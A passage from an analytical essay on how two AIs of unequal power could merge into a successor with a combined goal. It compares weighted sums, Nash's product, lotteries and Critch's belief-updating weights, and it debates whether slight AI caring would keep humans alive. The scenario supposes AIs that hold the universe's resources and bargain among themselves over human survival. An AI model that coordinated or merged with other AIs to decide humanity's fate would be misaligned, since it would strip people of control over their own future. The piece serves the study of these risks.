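Greenblatt's estimate was under a billionth, so the weak AI's weight would be enough to save humans even if the true figure were a million times higher.

The weak AI's goal has a weight of 0.001 in both cases. If that goal is linear in resources, it competes with the strong AI's goal for every unit, and each unit adds 999 times as much to the weighted total when it goes to the strong AI's goal. If the weak AI instead wants human survival, a tiny amount of resources satisfies its goal completely.

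### Multiplying them

The successor could instead multiply the two scores, using the weights as exponents. This is a weighted version of a bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. With linear goals, the successor maximizes

x^w × (1 − x)^(1 − w)

If either goal gets nothing, the product is zero, so the successor always gives something to both. To find the best division, we take the product's logarithm, w × log x + (1 − w) × log(1 − x). Giving slightly more to the weak AI's goal raises the first term at a rate of w ÷ x and lowers the second at a rate of (1 − w) ÷ (1 − x). The product is largest where these rates are equal, which is at x = w, so the weak AI's goal gets exactly 0.1 percent of the resources.

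This formula assumes that both AIs would get nothing if the talks failed. Nash's solution normally multiplies what each party gains over its disagreement point. Suppose that without a merger the AIs would waste a tenth of all resources guarding against each other, and the strong one would take the rest. The merger then saves 10 percent of the resources, and the weak AI gets a thousandth of that, or 0.01 percent of the total. In Nash's original version, the exponents are equal, so the weak AI would get half the savings, or 5 percent of the total. The students in Miller and colleagues' unanimity games shared their gains almost equally. A strong AI would presumably argue for exponents that match power, which the mathematics allows.

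If the weak AI wants only human survival, the weighted product gives that goal an expected share of resources no larger than the AI's weight, w. The successor's best choice is to let humans survive with probability w ÷ c, where c is the share of resources survival requires, or with certainty if c is less than w. If w is 0.1 percent and survival requires 1 percent of all resources, humans have a 10 percent chance. The weighted sum would give them no chance, because it allows survival only when that requires less than about 0.1 percent of resources.

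### Drawing lots

The AIs could also draw lots to decide whose goal the successor will pursue, giving the weak AI a 0.1 percent chance. For an AI with a linear goal, this is as good as a certain 0.1 percent of the resources. For an AI that wants humans to survive, the lottery is much worse, because humans die in 99.9 percent of cases. Even if that AI won, it would need only a tiny fraction of the resources.

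Both AIs would prefer a different agreement. The strong one could promise to keep humans alive in every case, which would use a billionth of the resources. In return, the weak one could give up its place in the lottery, which would save the strong one a thousandth.

| Rule | Weak AI wants resources | Humans, if survival costs a billionth | Humans, if survival costs 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Nothing | Survive | Die |
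| Weighted product | 0.1 percent of resources | Survive | 10 percent chance |
| Lottery | 0.1 percent chance of everything | 0.1 percent chance | 0.1 percent chance |

Lotteries make more sense for goals that a small share can't satisfy. Dai's AI, for example, needs 60 percent of the universe made into paperclips, so a guaranteed 0.1 percent is worthless to it.

Merging AIs could get some of both advantages by bargaining over a lottery that chooses the weights. They could agree on a 99.9 percent chance that the weak AI's goal gets a weight of a millionth and a 0.1 percent chance that it gets nearly all the weight. Suppose half of the weak AI's utility scale depends on human survival and the other half on getting a larger share of the universe. Humans would then survive whichever weight was drawn, and the weak AI would also have a small chance of getting the rest of what it wanted. If the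 AIs hold the lottery before they build the successor, the successor can be an ordinary expected utility maximizer with no preference for randomizing.

### Putting utilities on one scale

In the survival calculation, human survival was worth 1 point to the weak AI, and all the resources together were worth 1 point to the strong AI. Suppose the strong AI instead counts one point per galaxy, a billion galaxies are within reach, and keeping humans alive uses up one of them. The strong AI's preferences haven't changed, and the weak AI's goal still has a weight of 0.001. But saving humans now adds 0.001 to the weighted total and subtracts 0.999, so the successor lets them die. On this scale, the weak AI's goal would need a weight above one half for the successor to save them.

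The AIs therefore have to settle the scale and the weights together, because an AI that negotiated a generous weight but let its partner choose the scale could end up with nothing.

One obvious solution, scoring each AI's worst attainable outcome as 0 and its best as 1, works badly when power is very unequal. *Gains from trade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a republic that spans a galaxy and a slug that may or may not own one leaf. If both scales count equally, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production goes to satisfying the slug, and the republic would never agree to that.

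The post proposes that each party score its situation without a deal as 0 and complete control over the other party's decisions as 1. The republic would gain only a leaf from controlling the slug, so a leaf is worth one point to it, while the slug needs a galaxy to gain a point. In our merger, the strong AI has 99.9 percent of the resources and would gain the other 0.1 percent by controlling the weak AI, which would gain 99.9 percent by controlling the strong one. If their goals are linear, each unit of resources is therefore worth 999 times as many points to the strong AI. Adding the points has the same effect as using weights of 0.999 and 0.001, so this is one of the few rules that produce weights proportional to power without assuming them.

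The weak AI then loses even the 0.1 percent it started with. In the comments on the post, Dai pointed out that if Alice owns slightly more than Carol and both have linear goals, Alice gets everything. Another commenter added that Alice should then turn down an offer that would enrich both of them but leave Carol slightly ahead. According to the post, some deals will make a party worse off, but a party that doesn't know whom it will meet can expect to gain more from good deals than it loses from bad ones. This gives an AI little reason to accept a bad deal if it will merge only once and knows it is the weak one.

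The same scaling greatly favors parties that are easy to satisfy. In another of Dai's examples, Alice and Bob own one unit each. Alice values every unit equally, but Bob values anything beyond his first unit only a ninth as much and wants nothing beyond 1.9 units. Controlling Alice's unit as well would add so little to Bob's utility that the scaling multiplies his utility by ten, and he ends up with 1.9 of the two units. An AI that wanted only human survival might benefit in the same way, but so would any AI that rewrote its goals before the talks to look easily satisfied.

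Nash's product avoids the problem of units. If we multiply one AI's utility by ten, the product for every possible deal also rises tenfold, so the same deal still has the highest product. But the AIs still have to agree on what each would get without a deal, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own figure.

### The case for adding

The usual justification for a rule that can leave a member with nothing is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose the successor maximizes expected utility and respects any preference that both AIs share. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) explain that anyone who does both must rely on a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

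*A fungibility theorem*, another LessWrong post, reaches a similar result geometrically. Each plan open to the successor is a point on a graph, with the strong AI's expected utility on one axis and the weak AI's on the other. The successor can choose between two plans at random, so every point on the line between them is available too, and the area of possible results has no dents. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan is better for one AI without being worse for the other, so its point is on the area's outer edge. Because the edge has no dents, we can draw a straight line through that point without cutting into the area. The line's slope gives a pair of weights for which this plan has the highest weighted sum of the two expected utilities.

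So any sensible deal maximizes some weighted sum, but that tells us very little about which weights the AIs would choose. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal.

We can also work backward from an outcome to how much each party counted, as Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* explains. Under the weighted product, the weak AI gets a 0.1 percent share. With linear goals, each unit that one AI gains is a unit that the other loses, so the edge of the graph is a straight line, and its slope implies weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The same division of the universe therefore gives the weak AI a weight of 0.001 if we describe it as a product and 0.5 if we describe it as a sum.

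But weights of 0.5 wouldn't make the successor keep to that division, because they make every division equally good. A slight error in the weights in either AI's favor would give that AI everything. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the edge curves and the weights determine a single point. The weak AI could also insist that the successor's goal include a fixed budget.

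A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* also objected that AIs using Nash's method would find the deal first and only then calculate weights that reproduce it. A different set of options would give different weights, so the AIs might as well give the successor both utility functions and the bargaining rule. One reply is that the AIs can treat the entire future as a single choice among plans, each covering everything the successor might encounter. One pair of weights is then enough, provided the AIs agree on how likely each possible future is.

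### When the AIs expect different futures

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that when parties disagree about what will happen, a fixed split can leave both expecting less than they could. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the color. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

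This better plan requires weights that change after the robot sees the cake. With fixed weights, the robot halves the cake whatever its color if Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds. If her weight is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob always does.

Critch's theorem describes how. The machine must judge each party's goal by that party's own beliefs, and it must update the weights according to how well each party predicted what the machine observes:

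new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the party gave to the observations

If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, and she gets the whole cake. In effect, the machine settles a bet between them. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

A weak AI could gain or lose a lot from such bets. If its weight started at 0.001, ten observations that it had considered twice as likely as the strong AI had would raise its weight above one half. Twenty observations that the strong AI had considered twice as likely would instead lower its weight to just under a billionth, too low to save humans if doing so took a billionth of the resources.

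To avoid that risk, the weak AI could demand that humans survive whatever the successor observes. This plan is also Pareto optimal, since any change would lower the chance of the one thing the weak AI wants. It corresponds to a much higher starting weight, but the strong AI gives up very little.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that works this way. It moves around a grid for two parties who want it to reach different squares. The first party believes every move succeeds, and the second believes a fifth of them slip. In a version where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for the second party's square, then turned toward the first party's after eight successes in a row. In a version where moves could slip, its first move slipped. The first party had considered that impossible,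 so its weight immediately fell to zero and could never recover. A weak AI should therefore never be completely certain of anything it lets the successor bet on.

The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. AIs that pooled all their data before merging might have much less to bet on. Critch also expects that a party might trade some of its weight for the other's information, which would give a weak but well-informed AI another way to gain influence.

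### Would slight caring save anyone?

In these calculations, the weak AI's main goal was to keep humans alive. Greenblatt argues in his notes for Redwood Research that even a slight pro-human preference in a strong AI could be enough to achieve this, because keeping humans alive would take so few resources. Keeping them only as uploads, digital copies of their brains, might take closer to a trillionth of the AI's resources.

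Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would spare Earth just because it would lose little by doing so. He calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI surrounding the sun with solar collectors would lose about 0.000000045 percent of the energy it collects by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he won't give you that. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a small loss is enough by itself, but it doesn't refute Greenblatt, who is talking about AIs that care at least a little. A billionaire who ignores a stranger's request may give far more than $77 to a cause he likes.

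A reader of Greenblatt's notes made a stronger objection, that caring slightly about something need not lead to giving it a slight share of resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of his fruit budget on apples. Even if he likes some variety, he may stop after his five favorite fruits and never buy apples. A billionth of the AI's resources might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and the AI could have other uses for every one of them. On this view, a slight preference achieves nothing by default, and Greenblatt needs another reason for the AI to act on it.

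The shopper behaves like the successor that added two linear goals. Keeping humans alive is more like buying a single apple than stocking a pantry, because one surviving humanity is enough. Someone who wants only one apple will buy it if it costs less than a hundredth as much as a peach. Whether the AI would spare the resources to keep humans alive depends on how much it values them compared with a galaxy, which we can't work out from the fraction of the universe they would need.

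Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming a taste for variety or diminishing returns. He uses "a small amount of motivation" to mean that the AI will actually give up something like a billionth of its resources when it has to choose. He would call the peaches and apples a case of slight preference, and he agrees that an AI could prefer humans to survive and still choose the galaxy. He also agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would probably not spare them.

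The disagreement is partly about whether an AI would give up a fixed amount for human survival or a fixed share of what it has. Suppose one AI would give up a million stars. If human survival requires a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, it refuses, because that is 100,000 times more than it would give up. A second AI would give up a billionth of whatever it has. It agrees to give up the galaxy, and it would still agree if the universe turned out to be a thousand times larger and the amount required rose in proportion. Greenblatt expects an AI to care in something like the second way, and his critic expects the first.

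Greenblatt's evidence is that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, or kill aliens to take their resources when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little. The critic accepted that people often care in this proportional way but thought it a poor description of AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Another reader argued that a highly capable AI would lose much of its general ability if it were as insensitive to large numbers as people are. Greenblatt still thinks it plausible that such an AI's preferences wouldn't be entirely linear.

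Nobody has been able to test this on an AI that controls a galaxy's resources. The finding that current models work no harder for outcomes they rank highly gives the critics weak support, since it shows that an AI can have a preference and not act on it. But those models weren't choosing how to allocate resources, which is the decision that matters here.

If many AIs cared slightly about the same thing, a merger could make that caring more effective. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy of self-simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy used for something everyone values, such as a flourishing civilization. The value of either use grows in proportion to the number of galaxies. Acting alone, everyone chooses self-simulation, just as the shopper chooses peaches. But if they all agree to fund the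 shared good, each gets a million galaxies of it. Each of those galaxies is worth a thousandth as much to them as a galaxy of self-simulations, so the agreement is a thousand times better for everyone than acting alone.

The same arithmetic applies to a weighted sum. If n equally powerful AIs with different main goals merge, a unit of resources spent on one AI's main goal adds 1/n to the total. A unit spent on something they all value at a fraction s of their main goals adds s, because it counts in every AI's utility. The merged AI would therefore spend on the shared good if s is greater than 1/n. With a million AIs, a preference of one part in a thousand would be more than enough. With two, a slight preference wouldn't be enough, because they would have to value the shared good more than half as much as their main goals. Adding copies with the same main goal wouldn't lower the threshold,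 since resources spent on that goal would count for all the copies too.

### Leaving a cabinet, or living with a fixed goal

Some of these deals work only if nobody can leave afterward. Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob would rather go back to splitting it in half. If he could insist on that, Alice would expect it and do the same after a green cake, so both would get 20 instead of the 27 they expected from the deal. Critch and Russell note that such contracts depend on the parties remaining willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. In the grid experiment, Desai and colleagues found that the losing party's expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned away from that party's square, and they warn that this could tempt a party to end the cooperation.

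A coalition partner can leave, but a party to a complete merger can't. This makes bets and lotteries easier to enforce among AIs than among politicians. If the weak AI won a one-in-a-thousand draw, the strong AI would badly want to cancel the result, so the weak AI would need the strong one to give up its resources before the draw.

Permanence also protects a small weight, because the successor has no stronger partner looking for a chance to break the deal. It judges any change to its goal by the combined goal it already has, so it would normally count dropping the part about humans as a loss. If the AIs built it correctly, a weight of 0.001 should be as secure as one of 0.999.

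But the weak AI can't correct a mistake after the handover. Suppose both AIs expected human survival to take a billionth of all resources, and it turns out to take 1 percent. A successor that gives the weak AI's goal a weight of 0.001 in a weighted sum would then let humans die. A party in government could threaten to leave unless its partners renegotiated, but the weak AI would have needed to anticipate the surprise in the original goal.

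A much higher weight on human survival would cover this case, but it could leave few resources for the strong AI's goals, even if survival took only a billionth of all resources. With a weight of 0.999, the successor would spend almost everything it had to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk to humans. A strong AI would probably prefer to guarantee human survival up to a fixed limit, such as 2 percent of all resources. The weak AI could reasonably worry that survival will take ten times or even a million times more than estimated, and the guarantee would protect it against such errors as long as the resources needed stayed below the limit.

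The weak AI must also be confident that the successor has the goal the two AIs agreed on. A small party that discovers its partner has cheated may lose some months in office, but an AI that discovers this after the handover has lost all it bargained for. If the weak AI had a 50 percent chance of protecting humans without merging, it should merge only if it thought the successor was more than 50 percent likely to keep them alive.
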